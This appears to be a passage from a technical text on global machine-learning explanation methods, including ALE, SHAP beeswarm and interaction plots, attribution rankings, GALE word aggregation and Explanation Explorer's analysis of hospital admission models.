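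REPID finds a different set of regions for each feature, which is confusing when a reader wants to study several features. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, developed GADGET, which looks for one set of regions that works for many features at once. They applied it to a model trained on risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. On average, the model gave African-American defendants a slightly higher risk than white defendants. GADGET split the defendants by age and number of previous crimes, which removed 86% of the variation in the curves. The racial gap was especially large among defendants over 32 with more previous crimes and among younger defendants with fewer. This finding is about the model the researchers trained, not COMPAS itself.

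A large reduction in this variation does not guarantee an equally large improvement in how well the curves reproduce the model's predictions. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package that measures both. In its example, a neural network predicts hourly bicycle rentals. One average curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions, and adding regional curves raised this to 90.2%. The typical spread around the average curve for the hour fell from 96 rentals to 55. The package keeps a split only if it raises the share of variance reproduced by at least 1 percentage point. It rejected a split of the curve for working days because the split for the hour had already captured the same interaction.

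Gkolemis and colleagues write that a user who studies these curves understands 90.2% of the model's behaviour. This overstates the user's understanding, since the figure holds only if the user finds the right curve for every feature and adds up the values without error. The task grows quickly, because two features with four regional curves each can combine in 16 ways.

### Impossible inputs

Varying one feature while holding the rest fixed can create inputs that could never occur. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, gives the example of a young worker with many years in the same job. Using VINE, Britton once noticed unusually low predicted bicycle rentals in spring for the months from July to December. The data recorded both the season and the month, so changing only the month had created combinations such as spring in December.

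The model has no training examples of such inputs, so its outputs for them can be almost arbitrary, yet the partial dependence plot gives them as much weight as any others. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, illustrated the problem with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that were nearly equal in every instance. The true outcome was $x_1+x_2^2$, so the plot for $x_1$ should have been a straight line. For a decision tree fitted to 200 instances, partial dependence was far too high at low values of $x_1$, because the average included inputs with a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$. Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 new datasets. They predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, but many of their partial dependence plots were badly wrong, so good accuracy on real data does not rule out the problem.

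One precaution is to mark each ICE curve with a dot at the instance's real value. In Goldstein and colleagues' wine data, the predicted quality of low-alcohol wines appeared to rise at high pH, but no dots lay on that part of the curves because the training data contained no such wines.

Apley's solution, *accumulated local effects* (ALE), changes each instance only slightly. It divides the feature's range into intervals with edges $z_0, z_1, \dots$ and moves each instance only to the two edges of its own interval. It then averages the differences in the predictions and adds up these averages from left to right:

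$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(v)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(v)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\text{ in interval }k}\bigl[f(z_k,x_{-j}^{(i)})-f(z_{k-1},x_{-j}^{(i)})\bigr]-\text{constant}.$$

Here $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$, $n_k$ is the number of instances in interval $k$, and the constant makes the curve average zero over the data.

Suppose a model predicts hourly pay from age and years in the job. Two workers, aged 25 and 30, have been in their jobs for up to five years. Changing their tenure from zero to five years raises their predicted pay by £2 and £4, an average of £3. Two others, aged 45 and 50, have been in their jobs for five to ten years, and changing their tenure from five to ten years raises each prediction by £1. Before centring, the ALE curve is therefore at £0 for zero years, £3 for five and £4 for ten. Calculating it does not require a prediction for a 25-year-old with 30 years in the job. However,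 the curve does not trace any one worker's prediction, because its first step comes from the younger workers and its second from the older ones.

Averaging the predictions for workers with similar tenure would also avoid impossible inputs, but it would mix the effect of tenure with that of age. Taking the difference between two predictions for each worker removes age's separate contribution, because the worker's age is the same in both. In Apley's two experiments, the ALE curves were close to the true effects. ALE needs only two predictions per instance, whereas a partial dependence plot with 50 trial values needs 50.

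ALE is still an average, so it can hide opposite effects. If every dose interval contained equal numbers of patients like A and C, their rises and falls would cancel out. GADGET can search for regions where the local differences agree, and it is more reliable with ALE than with partial dependence when features are strongly correlated. Herbinger and colleagues tested this with a neural network and two features whose correlation was 0.9. Over 30 runs, GADGET first split on the correct feature every time with ALE, but only 70% of the time with partial dependence. At correlations of 0.7 or less, it chose the correct feature every time with either method.

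The result qualifies the REPID paper's theorem that correlation between the feature under study and the others does not influence the splits. The theorem takes the fitted model as given, but strong correlation leaves parts of the input space without data. A flexible model can behave erratically there, which distorts the ICE curves that REPID uses.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that when features are independent, adding up a model's partial dependence curves gives the best summary of the model possible with one curve per feature. They also prove that this fails when features are dependent.

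When features are correlated and interact, it may be unclear what a single curve should show. Apley considers a model that multiplies two positively correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a mean of zero. Partial dependence is flat for both, because the positive and negative effects cancel. The ALE curve for $x_1$ is U-shaped, because raising $x_1$ usually lowers the output when $x_1$ is negative and raises it when $x_1$ is positive. Apley regards neither curve as clearly more meaningful and advises also looking at the features' joint effect.

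## Plotting and averaging feature attributions over a dataset

A response curve covers one feature, so a model with 79 features needs 79 charts. Feature attributions are more compact, because each instance has one number per feature. For $n$ instances and $d$ features, they form a table with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, where $\phi_j^{(i)}$ is the contribution of feature $j$ to the prediction for instance $i$. An analyst can plot the whole table, or average each column to get one score per feature.

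### Exact Shapley values for tree models

Filling in such a table with Shapley values can be slow, because 79 features give about $6\times10^{23}$ sets $S$ of known features, each with its own average output $v(S)$. *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, introduced TreeExplainer, an algorithm that avoids going through all these sets when the model is made of decision trees. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an instance until the instance reaches an end point, or *leaf*, which holds an output. Gradient-boosted trees, like random forests, combine the outputs of many trees.

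To find $v(S)$ for one tree, we start at the top. If a question concerns a known feature, we follow the instance's answer. If it concerns an unknown feature, we follow both branches and weight each by the share of training instances that took it. The weighted average of the leaves is $v(S)$. TreeExplainer does this for all the sets at once by tracking what share of the sets of each size would reach each branch. For $d$ features and $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and $D$ levels, this reduces the number of steps per prediction from the order of $TL2^d$ to the order of $TLD^2$. With 79 features and 1,000 trees of 16 leaves and four levels, it falls from about $10^{28}$ to 256,000. The results are exact, so none of the scatter in the charts comes from random sampling.

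But they are exact only for a particular definition of $v(S)$. Filom's *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* presents two decision trees that compute the same function but get different feature rankings from the weighted-branch calculation. A variation on the toy lender shows how this can happen. Suppose that 40% of applicants have both a high income and savings, 40% have neither, 10% have only the income and 10% have only the savings. One tree splits on income first and another on savings first, but both approve the same people. For an approved applicant, the income-first tree attributes 0.45 to income and 0.15 to savings, while the savings-first tree reverses these values.

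The difference arises because the calculation uses the correlation between the features in only one direction. In the income-first tree, learning that income is high raises the average output from 0.4 to 0.8, since 80% of people with a high income have savings. Learning only that someone has savings raises it to just 0.5, because the tree still gives equal weight to its high-income and low-income branches. TreeExplainer also has a version that fills in the unknown features from a background sample of real instances, regardless of the values of the known features. This version depends only on the function's inputs and outputs, so it gives both features 0.3 whichever tree the lender uses, but it runs the model on unrealistic combinations of features, as partial dependence does.

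### Beeswarm plots

Lundberg and colleagues tried their methods on three medical problems, which an earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), also describes. The first model predicted deaths over 20 years among 14,407 people in a US health survey. The second predicted which of 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease would progress to kidney failure within four years. The third predicted how long hospital procedures would take.

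Their main display is the *beeswarm* or summary plot, which shows the whole table of attributions. Each feature has a row, and each person appears as one dot in every row. A dot's horizontal position shows the feature's attribution for that person. In the mortality model, a dot to the right of zero means the feature raised the person's predicted risk, and a dot to the left means it lowered it. The scale is logarithmic, so an attribution of 0.7 roughly doubles the predicted death rate. Colour shows the feature's own value, from blue for low to red for high. Dots that share a position pile up, so the row is thicker where there are more people.

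The age row runs from blue on the left to red on the right because the model predicts a higher risk for older people. The row for sex shows a higher risk for men than for women. In many of the blood test rows, most dots are close to zero and a thin tail stretches far to the right. High blood protein, for example, contributes little to an average over the population because few people have it, but it greatly raises the predicted risk for those few. Lundberg and colleagues point out that a single importance score mixes up the *prevalence* of an effect with its *magnitude*, while a beeswarm plot shows them separately.

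The long tails in the mortality model almost always point to the right. A measurement far outside the normal range can add a lot of risk, but hardly any measurement can lower it much. A bar chart of average importance could not show this because it doesn't distinguish between raising and lowering risk.

A beeswarm plot does not link a person's dot in one row to the same person's dot in another. A reader can see that some people have a large contribution from blood protein and some have a large contribution from blood pressure, but not whether they are the same people. The plot also does not show why two people with the same value of a feature, and therefore the same colour, have dots in different places.

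### Dependence and interaction plots

A *dependence plot* shows one feature from the beeswarm, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. Each dot is still one person. If the feature never interacted with others, everyone with the same value would have the same attribution, and the dots would form a single line. Vertical spread at one value therefore indicates interaction, and colouring the dots by a second feature can show which feature is responsible. In the original toy lender, where income and savings are independent, applicants with a high income would have dots at +0.375 and +0.125, and colouring by savings would completely separate the two groups.

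In the mortality model, the attribution of systolic blood pressure rose with the pressure itself, as a doctor would expect. Colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. ICE curves would also have shown this difference, but with a curve instead of a dot for each of thousands of people.

The vertical spread in a dependence plot mixes together the feature's interactions with all the others. To separate them, Lundberg and colleagues divide each Shapley value into a *main effect* and a set of *interaction values*, one for each other feature. For features $i$ and $j$, the interaction value is

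$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-2)!}{2\,(|F|-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the effect of knowing both features minus the sum of the effects of knowing each one alone. The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between $i$ and $j$. Subtracting all of a feature's interaction values from its Shapley value leaves its main effect.

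For the toy lender, the calculation gives:

| Applicant | Main effect of income | Main effect of savings | Interaction (both halves) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, savings | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| High income, no savings | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Low income, savings | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Low income, no savings | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

A high income now has the same main effect, +0.25, for every applicant who has one. Its Shapley value differed between applicants only because of the interaction.

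An *interaction plot* puts one feature's value on the horizontal axis and the interaction value on the vertical axis, and uses colour for the other feature's value. For age and sex in the mortality model, it showed that the extra risk of being male changed over a lifetime and was greatest at about 60. Lundberg and colleagues suggest this is likely due to heart disease, which kills more men than women around that age. In the kidney model, a high white blood cell count added more risk when the patient also had high urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove. The researchers suggest that inflammation and high urea nitrogen may together speed up the loss of kidney function. These explanations are hypotheses, because the plots show associations that the model learned and cannot show what would happen to a patient whose white cell count came down.

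### Monitoring plots

The same method can divide up a model's error instead of its output. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the true answer. Let $v(S)$ be the average loss when only the features in $S$ are known. A negative attribution then means that the feature made the prediction more accurate, and a positive one means that it made the prediction less accurate. A *monitoring plot* shows these attributions for one feature over time. Each dot is a prediction, placed horizontally by its order in the sequence and vertically by the feature's contribution to the loss, and coloured by the feature's value.

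To test the idea, Lundberg and colleagues trained the model of procedure times on one year of hospital records and ran it on the next three years, as if a hospital were using it. Partway through, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common kind of software bug. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, because most procedures took place in other rooms. The monitoring plot for room 6 clearly showed when the feature began to increase the error.

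The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had introduced on purpose. Soon after the simulated launch, the feature for general anaesthesia made a group of predictions much worse because of a temporary, previously unnoticed fault in the configuration of the hospital's electronic records. The feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, reduced the error at first, but it became less useful over the following months and eventually increased the error, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the procedure to treat the condition took.

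This kind of monitoring requires the true outcomes, which are known within hours for a procedure's length but only after 20 years for a mortality model. The procedure data also had 2,185 features. Nobody could watch a chart for each one, so a hospital would need an automatic test to choose which charts to show.

### Ranking by mean absolute attribution

Most people start with something much simpler than these plots. They take the average size of each feature's attributions, ignoring the signs,

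$$\bar\phi_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|,$$

and rank the features by the result. The SHAP software draws this ranking as a bar chart and uses it to order the rows of the beeswarm plot. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling out, but the ranking still cannot distinguish a small effect on everyone from a large effect on a few.

Suppose feature A adds 0.2 to the prediction for half of people and subtracts 0.2 for the rest, while feature B adds 10 for 1% of people and nothing for the others. The mean absolute attribution is 0.2 for A and $0.01\times10=0.1$ for B, so A ranks first. Yet B decides the outcome for some people, while A may never do so. If the model had hundreds of features, B might not appear in the beeswarm plot, because the software shows only the top-ranked features by default.

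Real Shapley values would bring the two scores closer together, since they measure contributions relative to the average prediction, which already includes 0.1 from B. B would then get 9.9 for 1% of people and −0.1 for everyone else, so its average absolute value would be 0.198, almost equal to A's score, although the two features affect predictions very differently.

Developers often drop the features at the bottom of the ranking. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) examines when this is safe, meaning that the feature has no influence on the model's output for any instance that could occur in the data. The paper shows that even an average of exactly zero does not guarantee this, because Shapley values also depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic combinations of features, which can cancel the feature's effect on realistic ones. The paper proposes shuffling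 each column of the data independently and averaging the attributions over the shuffled instances as well. A small average then does justify dropping the feature. The proof concerns a worst case, and an ordinary model is unlikely to produce such exact cancellation by chance. Cases like feature B are probably a more common danger, since B's low score is accurate but dropping it would still change 1% of predictions by 10.

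### Four rankings of the same features

Experienced users know about this weakness and rely on the ranking anyway. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who used explanation software in fields such as medicine, finance and retail. All ten used the mean absolute ranking, although the interviewers had not planned to ask about it. They used it to check that a model relied on sensible features, to decide which features to study in depth, and to describe the model to colleagues. Some complained that it underrates rare features with large effects.

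Okeson and colleagues therefore proposed showing three other rankings next to it. The *range* is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest attributions in the training data. The *typical range* is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which leaves out extreme cases. The *frequency in the top three* is the share of instances for which the feature has one of the three largest attributions.

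Here is how they would treat A and B, with the vote cut to a single feature because there are only two:

| Summary | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.2 | 0.1 | A |
| Range | 0.4 | 10 | B |
| Typical range | 0.4 | 0 | A |
| Frequency as the largest | 99% | 1% | A |

Only the range reveals B. The typical range is zero for any feature that contributes nothing to more than 95% of instances and pushes the rest in the same direction, so it would miss many of the rare effects in the mortality model. However, a single faulty record can give a feature an enormous range.

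The rankings also disagreed on real data. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss was only eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people had reported exceptionally large losses. Capital gain was third by mean absolute attribution, although it was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower mean, 0.43 against 0.73 for capital gain, but were in the top three for 34%.

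Their other model used the same US health survey as the mortality study. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range. The white cell count therefore affected predictions for a substantial group of people, while the red cell count's range may have come from a few outliers.

Seven of the ten developers came back for a second interview of about an hour. Four saw the census model and three, who worked with medical data, saw the health model. Each started with a notebook containing the usual ranking, a beeswarm plot, and a dependence plot for every feature. They explained what they thought the model had learned, how they would describe it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it. Then they answered the same questions with a second notebook that added the three other rankings.

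With the first notebook, most participants described the model using the top three to five features in the ranking. The second notebook made them less sure. One said it had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is", and another no longer knew which of the four charts to trust. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this effect because they thought the usual ranking made people overconfident.

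The developers used the extra rankings in two main ways. Three looked for features that ranked highly on all of them, such as age in the census model, and felt more confident about those features. Five looked for disagreements between the rankings and tried to explain them. One noticed that capital gain ranked highly by mean but not by frequency, and traced this to outliers in the data. Another followed the frequency ranking to the plots for diastolic blood pressure and found a group of patients with values below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person. The likely causes were missing values or typing mistakes.

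Much of the information in the second notebook was already in the first one's beeswarm plot, where a long thin tail indicates a large range. The developers were experienced users who had looked at that plot, but they overlooked this warning and gave simple answers. One of them said that the bar charts contained similar information but were much easier to read.

The study cannot show whether the developers understood the models better at the end, because nobody tested their answers against the models' behaviour. They became less confident, but that is an improvement only if they were overconfident before. Some of the new doubt may have come from hearing the same questions again, since everyone saw the notebooks in the same order. The study also had only seven participants, all experienced. They worried about time, and one said that developers in industry might well skip the extra charts when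 a deadline was close. The two faults they found in the data are probably the best evidence that the extra rankings are useful, since this evidence does not depend on whether anyone felt they understood the models.

### Averaging the weights of words

The choice of average matters even more for text, because most words are absent from most documents. van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, compared three ways of combining LIME explanations, which they call GALE. One was submodular pick's importance score $I_j$, the square root of a word's summed absolute weights. Another divides that sum by the number of explanations in which the word has a nonzero weight:

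$$I_j^{\text{avg}}=\frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{\#\{i: W_{ij}\neq 0\}}.$$

Suppose that "the" has a weight of 0.01 in 900 newsgroup posts and "hockey" has a weight of 0.5 in nine. Submodular pick gives "the" a score of $\sqrt{9}=3$ and "hockey" a score of $\sqrt{4.5}\approx2.1$, so "the" appears more important to the model. Averaging each word's weight over only the posts where it occurs gives 0.01 for "the" and 0.5 for "hockey", which reverses the order. Averaging this way would also give feature B a score of 10 and put it far above A.

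Averaging over occurrences has its own fault when a word matters for one class and not for others. If "goal" is decisive in posts about hockey but also turns up in posts about religion and electronics, the unimportant occurrences drag its average down. The third method therefore rewards words whose influence is concentrated in one class. It first calculates the share $p_{cj}$ of word $j$'s importance that comes from posts the model assigned to class $c$, and then the entropy of those shares:

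$$H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}.$$

Entropy is zero if all the importance comes from a single class and highest if it is spread evenly. The final score is

$$I_j^{H}=\left(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)I_j,$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. If "the" is the most evenly spread word, its score falls from 3 to zero. If "hockey" has weight only in posts that the model labels as hockey, it keeps its 2.1.

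van der Linden and colleagues tested the rankings by deleting words. They took each document, removed its words one at a time in the order of the global ranking, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A good ranking should cause a large fall after only a few deletions. They did this for a network that classified sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with an accuracy of 85%, and for one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with an accuracy of about 75%.

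The score from submodular pick did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and no better for the first few words. Its top words for the newsgroup topics included common words and punctuation marks. The other two methods did much better. Averaging over occurrences had a small advantage on the reviews, and the entropy method had a larger one on the newsgroup posts, which had 20 classes. All three rankings came from the same model and the same local explanations, so the differences were due entirely to the formula.

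The deletion test measures whether one global list can pick out the words that matter in each document. This is a demanding standard, and it penalises a list that begins with words found in almost every document. The result still counts against submodular pick, which uses the score that failed the test to choose which explanations to show a reader. If "the" scores as one of the most important words, submodular pick treats an explanation that includes it as valuable. The problem is smaller when explanations are limited to a few words, since common words with tiny weights then rarely appear in them.

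### Averaging within groups

An analyst can average over fewer instances at a time instead of looking for a better formula. Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek (2023), in *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer*, propose this for models that estimate the probability that a shot will produce a goal. They combine the SHAP values of all the shots by one player or team, because an explanation of one shot is of little use to a coach and an explanation of all shots contains nothing about a particular player. This "glocal" explanation, as they call it, is between global and local. They also list similar earlier work, such as a comparison of what mattered for predicting air quality in different European cities.

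Within a group it becomes useful to keep the signs. Because Shapley values have local accuracy, their signed averages over a group add up to the difference between the group's average prediction and the overall average. They therefore explain why a player's shots are more promising than other people's. Absolute values do not have this property, but they can show how much a feature matters within the group. In the toy lender the two kinds of average look like this:

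| Group | Income, signed | Savings, signed | Income, absolute | Savings, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with savings | 0 | +0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Applicants without savings | 0 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The signed averages attribute the whole difference in approval rates between the two groups to savings, which is correct because both groups have the same incomes. The absolute averages show that income matters three times as much among people with savings as among people without. The row for everyone shows neither of these facts, only that income and savings have the same score, which would also be true for many quite different models.

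Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give evidence that grouping helps on a real task in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*. They built a detector for customer-service chats that decides whether a customer is a person or a language model. Words that suggest a language model in one kind of message may be uninformative in another, so they grouped pieces of text by *dialogue act*, which is what the customer is doing with the words, such as stating a preferred area for a hotel. For each act, they combined the attributions of every word and phrase across the training data and kept lists of the top ones for "AI" and for "human". To explain a new message, the system finds its acts and adds up the scores from their lists.

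Yuan and colleagues compared these grouped lists with a single list for the whole dataset, using a deletion test like the one in GALE with up to 20 words or phrases. They tested two datasets (hotels and travel), both classes, and two formulas for combining attributions. In all eight combinations, deleting the words on the grouped lists lowered the detector's confidence significantly more than deleting those on the single list, in the statistical sense. In one example about travel plans, the grouped list for AI included questions such as "any recommendations?", while the list for humans included personal details such as "my wife". The single list contained influential phrases from across the dataset, many of them irrelevant to the message.

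Part of this advantage may come from overlap in wording. A list made from messages that do the same thing as the new one is likely to share more words with it, and deleting a word has an effect only if the message contains it. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower scores for messages classified as human to less overlap, because the wording of those messages varies more. Overlap helps someone trying to understand a particular message, since a list of words that aren't in the message explains nothing about it. The test doesn't show whether someone trying to understand the whole detector would learn more easily from a separate list for each dialogue act than from one short list.

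Yuan and colleagues also asked 13 people to compare the full explanation with a plain list of attributions for four messages, and 69% of the answers favoured the full explanation. The full explanation also described the attributions in ordinary sentences, so this result does not show that people preferred the grouping.

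## Grouping predictions that share an explanation

Before averaging attributions within groups, someone has to choose the groups, such as one team's shots or all the messages that state a preference. Instances can instead be grouped by their explanations. If each explanation is a set of features, instances with exactly the same set form a group.

Often, no single explanation covers a whole class. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a model that suggests where to take a friend. It suggests the beach on every hot day. It suggests the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if the day is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it suggests the cinema. Hot weather explains every beach suggestion, because any change in the weather changes the suggestion. The two sets of conditions for the mountains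 have nothing in common, so the mountain suggestions need two separate explanations.

### Removing features until the prediction flips

Krause and colleagues built their groups from a kind of explanation that Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, designed for text. Advertisers wanted to keep their advertisements off adult web pages, and website owners wanted to know why a classifier had flagged their pages. Martens and Provost define an explanation of a document $D$ as a set $E$ of its words such that removing all of $E$ changes the predicted class $C$, but removing only some of $E$ does not:

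$$C(D\setminus E)\neq C(D),\qquad C(D\setminus E')=C(D)\ \text{ for every smaller } E'\subset E.$$

In the hospital study, drugs take the place of words. The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 1 and predicts admission if the score is above a threshold.

In an invented example with a threshold of 0.5, a patient has received vancomycin (an antibiotic), sodium chloride (a saline drip) and ondansetron (a drug for nausea), and has a score of 0.80. The algorithm removes each drug in turn. The score is 0.60 without vancomycin, 0.70 without sodium chloride and 0.85 without ondansetron. Removing vancomycin lowers the score most, so the algorithm leaves it out and tests removing each of the other two. Removing sodium chloride as well lowers the score to 0.45, which flips the prediction. The explanation is therefore vancomycin and sodium chloride. A patient who also received a painkiller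 could have the same explanation and would then join the same group.

Martens and Provost prove that with a linear model, this search always finds the shortest explanation, because it removes the largest contributions first. They note that with other models, the search may miss shorter explanations.

Their algorithm gives up on some instances. Krause and colleagues wanted an explanation for every patient, so they made three changes:

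- They removed the limit on the length of an explanation.
- Sometimes removing any single drug leaves the score unchanged, for example because the model needs only one of two antibiotics to predict admission. The algorithm then removes a drug at random and continues. Once the prediction flips, it puts back any drug whose removal turned out to be unnecessary.
- If no removal ever flips the prediction, the patient's whole record becomes the explanation.

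The last change is necessary because the algorithm can remove drugs but not add them. Krause and colleagues ruled out additions because an unrelated drug with a strong effect on the score could outweigh the patient's own record.

Under these rules, the explanation for a patient who received only one drug is always that drug, whatever the model has learned. If removing the drug flips the prediction, the drug is the explanation by definition. Otherwise, the explanation is the whole record, which contains only that drug.

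The calculation can take several hours even for a small dataset, so the analyst has to run it before opening the display.

### Three linked views

The software, which Krause and colleagues released as *Explanation Explorer*, has three screens. The first shows how accurate the model is overall. It has a histogram of the scores, with correct and incorrect predictions marked, and a table that counts true and false positives and negatives. Clicking a bar selects the patients with those scores.

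Each row on the main screen represents one explanation, listing its first three features and the number of patients who share it. A coloured bar shows how many of these patients the model predicted would be admitted to hospital and how many it predicted would go home, with hatching for the wrong predictions. The last column shows an odds ratio comparing the patients in the row with everyone else.

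Opening a row shows the individual records. Each line is a distinct combination of drugs, and each column is a drug. The drugs that best separate the outcomes come first.

If $P_e$ patients in a row were admitted and $N_e$ were not, and $P_t$ and $N_t$ are the same counts for all other patients, the odds ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{P_e/N_e}{P_t/N_t},$$

and its 95% confidence interval is

$$\exp\left(\ln \mathrm{OR}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac1{P_e}+\frac1{N_e}+\frac1{P_t}+\frac1{N_t}}\right).$$

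An odds ratio above 1 means that admission was more common in the row than elsewhere. If the interval includes 1, the software draws it in red, because the difference could be due to chance.

One row comes from a later version of the model that also used diagnoses. Its explanation was the diagnosis "Unspecified", which 2,619 patients shared. The hospital admitted 2,105 of them. The test set had 123,664 patients, of whom about 20% were admitted, which gives these approximate counts:

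| | Admitted | Not admitted | Odds of admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation "Unspecified" | 2,105 | 514 | 4.10 |
| All other patients | 22,600 | 98,400 | 0.23 |

The odds ratio is $4.10/0.23\approx18$, with an interval from about 16 to 20. An unspecified diagnosis seems an odd reason to expect admission. Krause and colleagues found that the hospital had once let doctors leave out the diagnosis if they admitted the patient. They could not explain why a fifth of these patients had not been admitted.

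The odds ratio is calculated from patients' actual outcomes, so it measures how informative the group is about admission, not how well the model predicted it. The hatched bars show the model's mistakes. With many rows on the screen, some will stand out by chance. Among 100 groups with no real connection to admission, about five would have an interval that excludes 1.

### Predicting hospital admissions from medications

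At the NYU Langone Medical Center, preparing a bed for a newly admitted patient took about two hours. Meanwhile, the patient occupied an emergency department bed that someone else could have used. Predicting admissions early would let staff start preparing beds sooner. Drug orders were the earliest recorded sign of whether a patient would be admitted, since doctors placed them before lengthy tests and a diagnosis.

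The hospital's experts, a doctor and a machine-learning specialist, also co-wrote the paper. The team started with 5,980 patients and 398 drugs, then trained the models on 1,196 patients and tested them on the other 4,784. The hospital had admitted 28% of the patients.

They measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the test patients, a small neural network scored 0.80, and a random forest and a linear model each scored 0.79. The team chose the neural network for closer study.

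The most common explanation was sodium chloride alone. This was medically unsurprising, since many patients get a drip, but the row contained many mistakes and a mix of both predictions. The individual records showed that the model predicted admission for patients who had also received other drugs, and predicted that those who had received only sodium chloride would go home. The interval for the odds ratio included 1, so knowing that a patient was in the group was almost no help in predicting admission. Krause and colleagues concluded that the model had given predictive weight to a drug that mostly supports other treatments.

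That conclusion is only partly supported. The patients who received sodium chloride alone would have been in this row whatever the model had learned, because their records contained nothing else to remove. The patients who also received other drugs are better evidence, because the algorithm could have removed one of those drugs instead.

Other rows matched medical knowledge. Vancomycin and furosemide, a drug for heart failure, indicated admission. Ibuprofen indicated that the patient would go home, probably because the cause of the pain was often harmless. So did sodium chloride together with a painkiller or a drug for nausea.

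The team then sorted the rows with the odds ratios closest to 1 first. The explanation for one of these rows was two drugs, ipratropium bromide and albuterol sulfate, which treat asthma and chronic lung disease. The model predicted that these patients would go home, but the hospital admitted them at the same rate as everyone else. Their records contained no other drugs, so patients with identical records had different outcomes, and no model could separate them using this data.

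Diatrizoate meglumine, a contrast agent that patients take before a scan, caused a similar problem. An order for it shows that a doctor suspected something, but not what the scan found. Other drugs in the records could have separated the admitted patients from the rest, but Krause and colleagues warn that a rule based on those differences would overfit the test data.

A better algorithm would not have solved these problems, so the team decided to collect more information. They obtained a dataset of 154,580 patients with 1,709 drugs and 15,422 diagnoses. About 20% of the patients had been admitted. The test results were:

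| Model | First dataset, drugs only | Second dataset, drugs only | Second dataset, drugs and diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Linear model (logistic regression) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

When the models used only medication data, they all did worse than before, although they had far more training data. The histogram showed a large spike at a single score. The team selected the patients in that spike and found that 62,776 of them, about half the test set, had no recorded medication. The next largest group, whose explanation was ibuprofen, had 2,011 patients.

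The model predicted that all the patients without medication would go home, but the hospital had admitted 11,394 of them. That is 18% of the group, compared with about 22% of the other patients, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.8. The confidence interval excludes 1 because the group is so large. The association between being in this group and admission is therefore statistically significant, but it is almost useless for predicting who will be admitted.

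Krause and colleagues suspected that the hospital's system had not recorded many of the drugs. The first dataset had contained no patients without medication. When the team removed patients with no recorded medication from the second, the best AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.80, which matched the original result. An overall accuracy score would have shown that something was wrong, but the team found the cause by using the histogram and the explanations together.

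### Why the less accurate model was more useful

Adding diagnoses raised the neural network's AUC to 0.88, even when the data included the patients who had no recorded medication. In the display, almost every explanation now consisted of diagnoses, such as sepsis or a blocked small bowel, and the ambiguous rows for contrast agents and asthma drugs had disappeared.

But doctors decide whether to admit a patient at about the same time as they make the final diagnosis, so a prediction that uses the diagnosis would save the hospital little or no time. Krause and colleagues call this the label "leaking" into the features. In their view, the model had become roughly a table of the admission rate for each diagnosis.

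They would have been happy with a model that used drugs for most patients and diagnoses only for the ambiguous ones, but the explanations suggested that the model had not learned to do this. However, a feature left out of a smallest change may still have mattered. For example, vancomycin could have raised the score in a prediction explained by "sepsis" alone.

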